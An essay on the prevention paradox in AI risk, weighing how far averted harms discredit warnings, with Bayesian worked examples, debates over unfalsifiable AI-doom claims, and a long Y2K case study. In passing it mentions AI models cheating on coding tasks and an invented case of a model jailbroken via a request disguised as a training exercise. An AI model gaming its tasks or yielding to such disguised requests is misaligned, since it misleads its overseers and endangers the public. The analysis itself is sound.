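# The prevention paradox in AI risk: when successful safeguards make a warning look like a false alarm

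## What the prevention paradox is and how it applies to AI warnings

The prevention paradox is people's tendency to take a successfully prevented harm as evidence that there was no danger. A warning leads people to act, the action works, and the quiet that follows makes the warning look like a false alarm. Writers on public health and disaster planning have described the pattern many times. It now turns up in arguments about artificial intelligence, where some people use it to defend earlier warnings and others complain that the defence is too convenient. The process has five steps:

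1. An expert warns that a harm is coming.
2. People act on the warning and put safeguards in place (a safeguard is any measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe).
3. The harm does not appear.
4. Observers conclude that the expert exaggerated the danger.
5. The expert loses credibility, and the safeguards lose money and political support.

In an invented example, a company is about to release an AI model that writes software. One of its testers finds that a request disguised as a training exercise gets the model to produce working code for shutting down a water plant's pumps, and warns the managers that criminals will use it within a year. The company delays the release for six weeks, retrains the model until it refuses the request, and adds a filter that blocks similar ones. A year later, no water plant has failed, and a newspaper columnist who remembers the warning questions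 whether it was justified. The managers remember six weeks of lost sales and halve the testing team, leaving fewer people to look for the next flaw.

If the columnist has made a mistake, it is judging the tester's warning about a year without the fix by what happened in a year with it. What would have happened without the safeguards is called the counterfactual, and nobody got to see it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry made this point about Covid-19 in *A strange paradox*, published in The Conversation in April 2020. He argued that a critic of lockdown should look at how many people would have died without it, rather than at the actual death toll. Boudry also allowed that the forecasts might have been wrong anyway, because of a faulty assumption or a modelling error. Similarly, the tester may have been wrong even if the columnist's comparison is bad.

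In *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok describes how the last two steps affect the person who gave the warning: "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward." People blame the captain of the Titanic for hitting the iceberg, and Tabarrok asks how much credit he would have received for missing it. Officials who manage a threat well look as if they overreacted, which may make it harder for them to get the next measures accepted.

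### Rose's paradox and the newer one

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose introduced the phrase "prevention paradox" in 1981 with a different meaning from the one used here. Rose used it to describe how people at low or moderate risk of a disease account for most of the cases because there are so many of them. In Rose's figures for Down's syndrome, for example, mothers under 30 each faced a very small risk but had about half of the affected babies, while mothers of 40 and above, whose individual risk was far higher, had 13 per cent.

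A preventive measure can do a great deal for a population but very little for each person who takes part, since most of them would have stayed well without it. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* states both parts of this idea, which epidemiologists still test. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues followed a population sample for 29 years and found that most people at high risk did not develop dementia. They concluded that most future cases will arise among people whom doctors would consider at normal risk.

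Rose's paradox does not require anyone to misjudge a danger, as the newer meaning does, but in both, the people whom prevention helps cannot tell that it helped them. *The paradox of prevention*, a public-health essay, imagines a television series about lives saved by prevention, in which viewers tune in to learn whether Betty's blood pressure is still down. Prevention, in the essay's phrase, "succeeds when nothing happens". People can then easily conclude that nothing was going to happen, and during the Covid-19 pandemic Rose's phrase began to be used for that conclusion. The German virologist Christian Drosten was an early and prominent user of the phrase in this sense.

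Two other names fit the newer meaning better. A *self-defeating prophecy* is a prediction that causes people to act in a way that makes it untrue. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote of "suicidal" prophecies in 1936, and the Book of Jonah has an older case, in which the prophet announces the destruction of Nineveh, the inhabitants mend their ways, and the city stands. This name covers the warning, the action and the missing harm, and it is silent about what anyone concludes afterwards. *Preparedness paradox* covers the conclusion. Juliette Kayyem, a former official of the US Department of Homeland Security, defines it in NPR's *'The Devil Never Sleeps' makes the case for disaster preparedness* (2022): the more people prepare, the less destruction there is, and then everyone wonders why they prepared. (The phrase itself is older. General Omar Bradley used it before a US congressional committee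 in 1949, about the ruinous cost of keeping an army ready and the need to pay it.)

From here on, "prevention paradox" has only the newer meaning, the same as Kayyem's preparedness paradox. It differs from the *cry-wolf effect*, in which people respond less to warnings after the harm predicted by earlier ones did not occur. The cry-wolf effect can begin with a warning that was wrong or with one that was right and led people to prevent the harm, because the audience may be unable to tell the two apart.

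### Four situations that look alike from outside

In the hypothetical case, the columnist saw that no water plant failed that year. At least four different sequences of events could have produced that result.

| Situation | What happened at the water plant | What the fix did |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The pumps have no connection to any network, so the code could never have reached them. | Nothing; there was no danger to remove. |
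| Averted harm | A criminal gang tries the request, gets a refusal and gives up. Without the fix it would have stopped the pumps. | It prevented the harm. |
| Near miss | The filter lets one wording through. An intruder gets into the plant's controls, and a night operator notices and cuts the link. | Too little; the operator prevented the harm. |
| Luck | The fix never worked and the model would still write the code, but nobody happened to ask. | Nothing; the danger was still there. |

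A false alarm is a warning of a harm that would not have occurred even if nobody had acted. Taken literally, this definition also covers a lucky year, in which the harm could have occurred but didn't. The two differ in how likely the harm was. A plant with no network connection had no chance of suffering this attack, while the plant with the broken fix might have had a one-in-five chance and still got through the year without one. A near miss is a separate category, defined by how close events came to serious harm, regardless of whether a safeguard or chance stopped them.

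A warning can also look like a false alarm because it came early. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of an ageing president whose risk of newly developing dementia is about 4 per cent a year. Sensible people will raise that possibility long before it comes true, so several alarms may come to nothing even though the danger has not diminished. Anyone who calls a warning a false alarm should therefore say over what period, because a president who stays well this year may still develop dementia within the decade.

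Real cases rarely fit the table neatly, but one that Kayyem describes comes close. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan struck two nuclear plants, Fukushima and Onagawa. Onagawa was nearer the epicentre and was hit harder, but its operators had built and trained for such an event and shut the plant down safely, while Fukushima melted down. We can see the harm Onagawa averted because Fukushima is an *unprotected comparison*, a place that faced the same danger with weaker safeguards.

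Without a comparison of that kind, people can explain the same quiet outcome in incompatible ways. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, recalls that the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared in 1979 that the world was moving towards a nuclear third world war. Mueller takes the absence of that war as a sign that the international system was stable. *Pandemic Ethics* (2020), an essay on an Oxford ethics blog, points out that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led to the hotline between Moscow and Washington and to the Partial Test Ban Treaty. On that reading, safeguards were partly responsible for the later peace. A third reader might attribute it to luck. Mueller also quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial on society's ability to restrain dangerous innovations. Such restraint is itself a safeguard, so his position is less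 settled than it looks.

Morgenthau, however, cannot use the prevention paradox as a defence. He wrote that he did not believe anything could be done to prevent the war, so its absence counts against him whatever the reason for it. Only someone whose warning left room for action can use this defence. The best such warning is a *conditional warning*, which specifies what will happen, how likely it is and by when, if a named safeguard is missing.

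With AI, people disagree even about which events count as near misses. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern on the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Gwern argued that a "warning shot" is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and that what one person calls a warning shot another calls a minor, easily patched bug.

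### Whether the danger was real and whether the response was proportionate

People who agreed on the right row of the table could still disagree about whether the six-week delay was justified. Whether a response was proportionate is a separate question from whether the danger was real. A response is proportionate if its burdens were reasonable given how likely and how bad the harm looked at the time.

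The two answers can differ in either direction. If a filter that took two days to build would have stopped the gang, then the danger was real but the company spent more than it needed to. Kayyem describes the reverse case. After the 2004 tsunami killed about 250,000 people, the authorities taught coastal communities to run to high ground when the sea draws back. Some years later, another large undersea earthquake set off the alarms, people ran, and no wave came. That was a false alarm by the definition above, since nobody would have drowned by staying put. But running was right given what people knew at the time, and Kayyem counts the episode as a success.

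Critics of a warning often confuse whether the forecast was sound with whether acting on it was reasonable. The Maclean's article *Weaponizing the paradox of prevention* collected examples from the first months of Covid-19, including the broadcaster Laura Ingraham, who thought Americans "should be furious" about the money going to a response based on "faulty numbers". A toll below the forecast does not show that the numbers were faulty, and even if they were, the spending might still have been a reasonable bet.

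Defenders of safeguards also infer too much from the absence of disaster. Kayyem says the effort to repair the Y2K computer bug was successful "because nothing happened" on 1 January 2000. This is the columnist's reasoning in reverse. Even if that inference were sound, it would not show that the repairs were worth their cost.

The same confusion runs through the current dispute over AI. The title of Lind (2026), *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, seems to deny the danger, but much of the argument concerns the response. Lind holds that existing laws, with modifications, are adequate for threats from AI, and that regulators should treat AI as a tool with particular uses in fields such as medicine and commerce. Someone could accept much of this and still think the danger grave, while others might want a new statute even if they thought the danger slight. Mueller, by contrast, disputes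 the danger itself. Evidence about what would have happened without safeguards bears directly on Mueller's claim but only partly on Lind's, which also depends on how well courts and regulators do their work.

### Three views of AI warnings

The paradox matters more for AI as models grow more capable. Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that early models did little harm mainly because they were rarely much help to anyone who wanted to cause it. Later models could help, but safeguards at several stages stand in the way. If that is right, early and later years with little harm look the same in the news but have different causes.

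At least one AI warning has a deadline that has not yet passed. In October 2026 the news site Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, which they expected within six to twelve months. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, replied within the week that cybersecurity policy had followed this "failed script" for thirty years. If no such catastrophe happens within the twelve months, Lawson will already have published one explanation, and the companies will be able to point to whatever defences they built in the meantime.

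Three views of such episodes compete, and the evidence from other fields bears on each.

Leicht argues that the prevention paradox would damage any AI safety expert's credibility, however carefully they spoke, because successful safeguards leave little for the public to see. Leicht adds that near misses, such as a test that catches an unreliable model before release, rarely make national headlines.

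On the second view, the damage is avoidable because it comes from how particular experts behaved. *Trust is gone*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the paradox "almost always a communication issue". On this view, experts would keep most of their standing if they stated the conditions and dates of their warnings beforehand and showed afterwards what the safeguards had stopped.

The third view is that the paradox is often an excuse for warnings that were wrong. Mueller complains that people who give AI a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can claim, if humanity survives, that they were 90 per cent right. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for a campaign against AI harms, argues that the motive for alarming predictions is to advertise the power of the product, and says that earlier ones have not "come to pass".

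## What the absence of harm can and cannot prove

Each of these views depends on how much a year without harm should lower confidence in a warning. Usually it should lower it somewhat, but the more likely such a year would have been if the warning were true, the smaller the drop should be. Good safeguards can make a year without harm very likely even when the warning is true.

### Working out the effect of a quiet year

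Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, lets us put numbers on this. It needs three of them:

- π (the Greek letter pi) is the observer's belief that the warning is true, before anyone knows the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- p is the chance that the harm occurs within the stated period if the warning is true and nobody puts safeguards in place.
- e is the share of that chance that the safeguards remove. Useless safeguards have an e of 0 and perfect ones an e of 1.

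Assume also that the harm cannot occur if the warning is false. If the warning is true, safeguards cut the chance of harm from p to p(1 − e), which leaves a chance of 1 − p(1 − e) that nothing happens. If it is false, nothing happens for certain. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how likely it made the quiet year, then divides by the total:

belief after a quiet year = π(1 − p(1 − e)) / [π(1 − p(1 − e)) + (1 − π)]

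In the water plant example, an observer starts out undecided about whether the tester's warning is true, so π = 0.5. If it is true, the chance of an attack within the year is 80 per cent if the company does nothing, so p = 0.8. A fix that removes 95 per cent of that chance (e = 0.95) leaves a 4 per cent chance of an attack and a 96 per cent chance of a quiet year. After a quiet year, the observer's belief in the warning falls from 0.5 to 0.48/0.98, or 0.49. The columnist, who has forgotten the fix, in effect sets e to 0. The chance of a quiet year if the warning is true is then only 20 per cent, and belief falls from 0.5 to 0.1/0.6, or 0.17.

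Tabarrok met a critic who dismissed the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as exaggerated because the disaster never came. *The Prophet's Paradox* points out that the response to those warnings helped prevent it.

Setting e to 0 is not always a mistake, though. If the fix really did nothing, 0.17 is the right answer. So the argument comes down to how good the safeguards were, and the quiet year is poor evidence on that point. To see why, give the observer some doubt about the fix as well as about the danger:

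| Possibility | Belief before | Chance of a quiet year | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No danger | 50% | 100% | 63.3% |
| Real danger, fix removes 95% of it | 25% | 96% | 30.4% |
| Real danger, useless fix | 25% | 20% | 6.3% |

The quiet year has nearly ruled out the third possibility, but it barely helps distinguish between the first two, no danger and a good fix. Their odds were 2 to 1 before and are about 2.1 to 1 now. Ten quiet years in a row would bring them only to about 3 to 1. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as whether the pumps had a network connection or what happened where nobody applied the fix.

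### Warnings of unlikely harms

A year without harm can also be weak evidence against a warning that nobody acted on. If the tester warned of a 10 per cent chance of harm and the company ignored the warning, p is 0.1 and e is 0. Belief in the warning then falls only from 0.5 to 0.45/0.95, or about 0.47, because even when such a warning is true, no harm follows nine times in ten.

*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (Woods, 2022) describes a boy who warns villagers of a 5 per cent chance of a wolf. They find none and decide he is an alarmist, and on the third day they stay in bed and the wolf eats them. If the boy is well calibrated, meaning that a wolf appears about 5 per cent of the time when he gives that estimate, he will raise about twenty alarms for every wolf. The villagers can use his record to test his estimates, but this takes many alarms. If his estimates were right,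 fourteen alarms in a row without a wolf would have a probability of about 50 per cent. Sixty in a row would have a probability below 5 per cent, and by then the villagers could reasonably think his number too high.

Listeners also need to hear the probability. A commenter on *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* distinguishes a boy who announces a 5 per cent chance of a wolf from one who shouts that a wolf is in the village whenever he thinks the chance is at least 5 per cent. People would learn, with some justification, to ignore the second boy, as they ignore over-sensitive car alarms.

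Whether to act on a 5 per cent chance of disaster depends on how the harm from ignoring it compares with the burden of acting. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one is much worse than treating a false alarm.

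Price's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after 24 shuttle flights without a disaster. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100, a thousand times higher. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79 per cent chance of 24 safe flights in a row. An observer who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should still have given the engineers' one a 44 per cent chance of being right after those flights, because the safe record was only weak evidence for choosing between them.

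### What unprotected comparisons add

Suppose twenty plants use a similar model without the fix, and the warning implies that each has a 20 per cent chance of failure this year. If the warning is true, the chance that none of them fails is 0.8 to the power of twenty, or about 1.2 per cent. An observer who gave the warning a 0.5 probability of being true should lower that to about 0.01 after seeing no failures. If all twenty plants had the fix, which removes 95 per cent of the risk, a true warning would imply a 1 per cent risk at each plant and an 82 per cent chance of no failures. The observer's probability should then fall only to 0.45. The best-known real comparison of this type is with the countries that did little about the Y2K bug.

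The calculation assumes that the plants fail independently. If one shared flaw would bring down all twenty or none, they amount to a single trial, and there is an 80 per cent chance of a clean record even if the warning is true. The calculation also assumes that the plants are unprotected. A plant that spent nothing on its own defences still benefits if a filter stops the only model capable of writing the attack code from producing it. The right comparison would then be with a model that lacks the filter.

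In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, gives further reasons why protected and unprotected groups can fare alike even when a safeguard is worth having. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks. Attackers may leave a weakness alone while an easier route is open. And if an attack hits one user in a million each year, it would probably take several years of data on millions of users to show that a countermeasure made a difference. For the same reason, a sample of twenty plants that is large enough to study a 20 per cent risk would be nearly useless for a 0.1 per cent risk.

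### The objection that such warnings cannot be tested

The columnist's mistake was forgetting the fix. A more careful critic could still object that if an attack on a water plant would have proved the tester right, and a quiet year proves that the fix worked, then nothing that happened could have proved the tester wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, showed in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* that nobody can consistently reason this way. His rule is that a person's belief before seeing the evidence must equal the average of the beliefs they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. The undecided observer of the water plant with the good fix expects a 2 per cent chance of harm, which would raise belief to 1, and a 98 per cent chance of quiet, which would lower it to 0.49. The weighted average is 0.5, where the observer started.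 Quiet must therefore lower belief whenever harm would raise it, though perhaps by very little.

Yudkowsky's example is the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, in which both a wicked life and a virtuous one counted as proof of guilt, since witches were thought to pretend to be good. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* gives a modern example from February 1942, when Earl Warren, testifying in favour of action against Japanese-Americans, was asked about the lack of sabotage so far and called it "the most ominous sign in our whole situation." The lack of sabotage made it less likely that there were any saboteurs at all. A partial defence of Warren is that, if saboteurs existed, their silence might suggest a disciplined group waiting for orders rather than a careless one. Similarly, in the table above, a quiet year favours "danger with a good fix" over "danger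 with a useless fix" but lowers the total probability of danger.

So a defender may say that the quiet year is about what they expected. They may not say that it shows they were right.

Herley objects that many warnings avoid even this small loss because they have no date. Nobody can refute the claim that a six-character password will be guessed, because however long it survives, it could still be guessed later. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble. In the formula, p has no fixed value until someone states the period it covers, and a defender of the warning can lower p after every quiet year.

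One successful attack is enough to refute the claim that a safeguard is sufficient, but no observation can refute the claim that it is necessary. Safeguards therefore accumulate, because people add them in response to new fears and never get evidence that one can be removed. Herley cites the advice to use a different strong password for every account, which for someone with 100 accounts is equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. Herley concludes that people get no feedback on whether such measures work and have no good way to rank them, not that the measures are worthless. The same worry applies to Price's low bar. Even if a large enough disaster deserves consideration at almost any probability, a government with a limited budget still has to choose among disasters, and Price's principle is of little help if nobody can test the probabilities.

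Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, turn the charge on Yudkowsky himself and on Nate Soares, his co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three run the AI company Mechanize and say they are replying to people who tell them their work will destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that AI systems trained by present methods will acquire alien goals and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. They consider the friendly behaviour of today's chatbots weak evidence about those goals, because developers trained the chatbots to behave that way. Barnett and his co-authors reply that one could likewise explain a colleague's home-made cookies as generosity or as a plot to poison everyone in the office. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about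 earlier ones.

I think the critics are partly right. One can consistently claim that the disaster is possible only above some threshold of power. The chance of it is then near zero for today's systems whether or not the theory is true, so its absence so far should not change anyone's belief in the theory. But Yudkowsky and Soares also cite present misbehaviour as evidence, including models that cheat on coding tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". By Yudkowsky's own rule, anyone who counts bad behaviour as evidence for the theory must count good behaviour as evidence against it. Each instance of good behaviour may be very weak evidence, since good behaviour is common and the theory allows for it, but there are a great many instances.

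The critics' best evidence does not show that there was no danger, either. They say that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw problems and patched them, which is an argument for a high e. A person could accept this and still believe that unpatched models would have done serious harm. The two sides actually disagree about whether e will stay high for much stronger systems. Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to get one try at aligning a system powerful enough to kill everyone, while the critics expect a long series of intermediate systems on which developers can find and correct mistakes.

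To escape the objection, a defender must issue a conditional warning before the outcome, give figures for both p and e, and name an observation that would count against the warning. Herley's version is to state the conditions under which a safeguard must make a visible difference, so that finding no difference refutes the claim. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague to count as a condition, but "At least one in ten plants using a model without this filter will suffer such an attack by December" would be specific enough. A later section discusses such conditional warnings as a remedy.

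Committing to a value for e in advance matters because e is the easiest number to adjust afterwards. Suppose the tester had complained at the time that the fix would remove only 30 per cent of the danger. With p still at 0.8, a quiet year should then lower belief from 0.5 to 0.31. People who call safeguards inadequate while campaigning for stronger ones cannot later credit the weak ones with the quiet year unless they admit to having misjudged them.

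### Predictions that change their own outcome

Philosophers of science have discussed a more general form of the problem since Merton wrote about suicidal prophecies. In a standard example, which Roger Buck gave in 1963, an economist forecasts a wheat glut and a fall in price. Farmers believe the forecast and plant something else, so the glut never comes. Buck called such predictions "reflexive", and his definition depends partly on what would have happened if the forecast had stayed private.

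Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, objects that nobody can observe what would have happened. He proposes comparing the predictions a theory gave before people believed it with those it gave afterwards. The claim that the economist's forecast defeated itself is plausible if the theory predicted wheat prices correctly while it was unpublished and went wrong once farmers started to act on it, but the claim fails if the theory was wrong all along. For the water plant, this would mean checking how many of the tester's earlier warnings came true when the managers ignored them. This is a useful check on people who have made many predictions, but it is much less useful for a harm without precedent, where the only unheeded predictions will be about smaller or different things.

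The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that a forecaster can find a number that will still be correct after people respond to it, provided that the response changes smoothly with the forecast and the quantity being forecast stays within fixed limits. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 attacks will occur if nobody expects any, and that each attack in the published forecast leads people to prevent 0.8 of one. A forecast of 100 would then result in 20 attacks and look badly wrong, while a forecast of 56 would result in about 55 and look excellent.

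The more accurate forecast results in 35 more attacks than the forecast of 100. Boudry wrote in The Conversation that prophets of doom with a conscience will do their utmost to make their own predictions fail, so such a forecaster will predict 100 attacks. Critics then have a fair reason for suspicion, because a forecaster who knows that bigger numbers lead to more action has a motive to inflate them. The forecaster can avoid this problem by saying "100 if nobody acts", which is true and may well get the same response.

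Harel argues that the theorem often fails in practice, because reactions can jump suddenly (as sales may when a price reaches $40) or take a form nobody could have foreseen. He imagines a physicist who correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads the prediction and invents a technology that can. The physicist could not have stated e beforehand, because it depended on an invention that did not exist yet. So a defender who underestimated the safeguards may have made an honest mistake, but they should be able to point to the invention.

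### Repeated alarms about a rising risk

The discussion so far has assumed that the danger stays the same from year to year. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten considers dangers that grow. A doctor tells a patient not to take 100 mg of an untested drug because it might be unsafe. The patient takes it and is fine, and the same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient now thinks the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies.

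Alexander also works through an example about whether supplying new weapons to Ukraine would provoke Russia into using a nuclear weapon. If the chance is 2 per cent for each new weapon under one theory and zero under another, an observer who starts out thinking the theories equally likely should still give the first a 48.5 per cent probability after three weapons and no escalation.

That calculation assumes the same risk at each step, and the case for caution is stronger when the risk rises. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the doctor's theory implies risks of death of 1, 3, 10 and 60 per cent at the four doses, and that the patient at first considers it equally likely that the theory is right and that the drug is harmless. After three safe doses, the patient's confidence in the theory should fall from 50 to 46 per cent. But the risk of death from the fourth dose is 46 per cent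 of 60 per cent, or about 28 per cent, compared with half a per cent for the first. The patient should therefore be far more afraid of the fourth dose than of the first, even though three safe doses are a reason to trust the theory slightly less.

Alexander thinks critics of AI safety make the patient's mistake. He says opponents of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, complained that people had worried about models trained with 10²³ operations, then 10²⁴, and were now worrying about 10²⁵, though no harm had followed. He replies that it would be surprising if AI had still not become dangerous by 2500, and that it makes sense to keep checking whether it has reached that point.

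He limits the argument with the example of Penny Panic, a character who announces before every election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. Nothing makes that outcome more likely from one election to the next, so her failed predictions count against her. She loses credibility quickly if she said 98 per cent each time and slowly if she said 2 per cent.

The argument works only if we have separate reason to think that the risk is rising. Toxicology gives us that reason for drugs, and growing capabilities may give it for AI, but AI safeguards may be improving too, and what matters is the risk that remains after both. "Some time before 2500" names a period, unlike the claims that Herley says nobody can refute, but the date is too distant to test anyone's warning today. Alexander's reasoning shows that the absence of harm at lower levels is weak evidence of safety at higher ones,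 but it doesn't justify a failed prediction that a particular model would probably cause a catastrophe.

### When monitoring makes the danger visible

In *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025), Grace Kind describes a case in which preparing for a danger makes it more visible. One civilisation watches for asteroids and deflects those on course to hit it, so it has a record of threats and good reason to think its programme worthwhile. A second civilisation doesn't look, and it considers its policy a success as long as no asteroid hits. If one does hit, nobody is left to reconsider, so neglect always looks safe to the people practising it.

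With a 1 per cent chance of impact each year, about 37 per cent of neglectful civilisations would last a century, and none of the survivors would have recorded an impact. Kind compares this to the "anthropic shadow", the idea that observers will never find in their own past a disaster that would have left no observers. The point holds only for harms on that scale. People survive the failure of a water plant, so if an unprotected plant runs without failing, that is evidence of lower risk.

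A company that keeps no log of suspicious requests will have no threats on record, even if criminals approach it as often as a company that logs every one. An empty record is therefore no evidence of safety. A long record may overstate the danger, since an overly sensitive filter will also stop students and novelists. Astronomers can calculate from an asteroid's orbit whether it would have hit Earth, but nobody can do the same for a blocked request, because the harm depended on what the sender would have done next.

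## The Y2K bug and the countries that did little about it

Y2K, short for "year 2000", was a fault in the way many computers stored dates. Some countries spent heavily to fix it and others spent little, but none suffered the collapse that the more pessimistic forecasters had expected.

Programmers in the 1960s had very little memory to work with, so they wrote 1950 as 50, and the habit outlasted the shortage. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, gives an example of the problem. To find the age of someone born in 1950, a program with two-digit years subtracts 50 from 99 in 1999 and correctly gets 49. In 2000, it subtracts 50 from 00 and gets −50. The program might then carry on, store the wrong number in its records, or stop working, and it was very hard to predict which.

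Programs also sort records by date and compare dates to see whether something has expired. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recounts a story that Marks and Spencer's stock system rejected a delivery of tinned meat in the late 1980s because it read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. Some programmers had used the year 99 to mark the last record in a file, and others had forgotten that 2000 was a leap year.

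Programmers repaired the bug in two main ways. One was to give every year four digits, which Joho the Blog's *Y2K’s 1% solution* calls "the right way". This meant finding every place where a program used a date, often in old code that nobody had documented. The other was windowing, which kept the two digits and added a rule such as treating years from 00 to 20 as part of the 2000s. Windowing was quick and cheap. In *Could Lazy Y2K Fixes Still Haunt Us?*, the forum user anorlunda quotes a *New Scientist* estimate that it was used on 80 per cent of computers. It only postponed the fault, and some software failed when the window ran out in 2020.

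There was no agreed way to count the cost. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives several estimates. The Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion, including a little over $8 billion by the federal government, while the consultancy Gartner put it at $150 billion to $225 billion. The research firm International Data Corporation estimated worldwide spending at $320 billion, and a *Newsweek* journalist estimated it at $500 billion. Some of this money paid for new equipment that companies would have bought a few years later anyway.

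### The sceptical case

Before the event, the Australian economist John Quiggin wrote newspaper columns doubting the scale of the danger. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) argues that most of the money spent on the bug was wasted and that the evidence for a cheaper approach was available early in 1999.

Much of his case concerns people who did little and came to no harm. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was. Italians repaired only critical systems, and most campaigners thought those repairs were inadequate. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around New Year. In Eastern Europe, where governments had more pressing worries, people almost entirely ignored the problem. The American and Australian governments made plans to evacuate all but essential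 embassy staff from some unprepared countries. But computers in Eastern Europe kept working after midnight, which came hours earlier there than in New York.

In the United States, too, surveys had found that many of the 23 million small businesses were not ready, yet they reported few failures. In *Y2K*, a blog post written twenty-five years later, Quiggin says that schools also did little or nothing. All this is strong evidence against the warning if these groups really were unprotected.

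Quiggin's other main argument was that failures should have started well before 1 January 2000, because many programs work with future dates and many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999. Gartner, which also sold advice on the bug, estimated that 35 per cent of problems would occur during 1999, 10 per cent on 1 January 2000 and 55 per cent in the rest of 2000. On those figures, 2000 would bring a little under twice as many failures as 1999. Nobody had reported a critical system failing in 1999, so Quiggin reasoned that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

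An estimate of zero was too confident, because a few failures could have been likely in 1999 and been avoided by luck. Still, 1999 was quiet enough to discredit the larger forecasts. According to Archives of IT, the research firm Forrester had predicted that 300 of the world's largest corporations would have serious failures in critical systems. If Gartner's proportions held for such failures, about 105 of those corporations should have had one before the end of 1999.

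Companies with large repair programmes may have had a quiet 1999 because they first repaired whatever would fail first. A defender could argue that 2000 was therefore still dangerous, but the order of repairs cannot explain why unprepared companies also had a quiet 1999.

### Fix on failure

Quiggin's cheaper alternative was "fix on failure", which means leaving a program alone until it goes wrong and then repairing it, as organisations do with most bugs. This saves the labour of searching millions of lines of code for faults that may not matter, but any fault that does matter can cause damage before it is repaired. The approach therefore suits a payroll program whose mistakes a clerk can correct by hand, but it would be reckless for air traffic control. Quiggin made an exception for "a few mission-critical systems".

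Quiggin's best evidence came from officials on the other side of the argument, at the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the American effort. To explain why small businesses had reported so little trouble, they pointed to surveys from before the date change in which over 70 per cent of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches. The public had heard about almost none of these, because companies had fixed them before customers noticed. Quiggin replied that these firms had used fix on failure successfully.

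The approach works less well when many things break at once. A software engineer who had worked on systems for pathology laboratories made this point in a comment on Quiggin's blog post. Blood samples perish and some tests are urgent, so a laboratory whose instruments all fail on the same morning has to handle a growing backlog while it fixes the bug.

Few managers could safely choose fix on failure, even where it made sense. Quiggin explains that a manager who proposed waiting would get modest credit for the savings but heavy blame, possibly in court, for any breakdown. A manager who paid to repair everything ran little risk, because people could always attribute a quiet New Year to the repairs. Managers who may have spent too much were protected because no one knew what would have happened without the repairs.

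### What tests found and what broke

Engineers could see some of what would have happened without repairs by setting clocks forward. In mid-1997 Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in Michigan. The security system shut down, and nobody could get in or out. The time clocks also failed, so the company could not have paid its workers.

Thomas takes that example from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which the United Nations set up in February 1999 with World Bank funding. He led the international Y2K work of the consultancy Deloitte and later audited the programme for Britain's air traffic control, so he knew the repairs first-hand and had a professional stake in their reputation.

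The Center also described a date fault that did physical damage. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the control system at an aluminium plant subtracted 366 from 366, got zero where it needed a positive number, and shut the plant down. Equipment was damaged and production stopped for a long time. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania, which ran the same software, heard the news in time to override the system by hand. The fault came from the leap year rather than from two-digit years, but it shows that a date error could damage machinery. Fix on failure worked well for the second plant because its staff had warning from the failure at the first.

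Both sides can use the results from the food company Kraft. It tested 832 of the small computers that control factory machinery. About a tenth of them used dates, and 4 per cent of those, or roughly three, had faults that would have mattered in 2000. Kraft would have had to stop any production line whose controller it could not trust, since undercooked food is dangerous. But it had to run about 250 tests for every fault it found.

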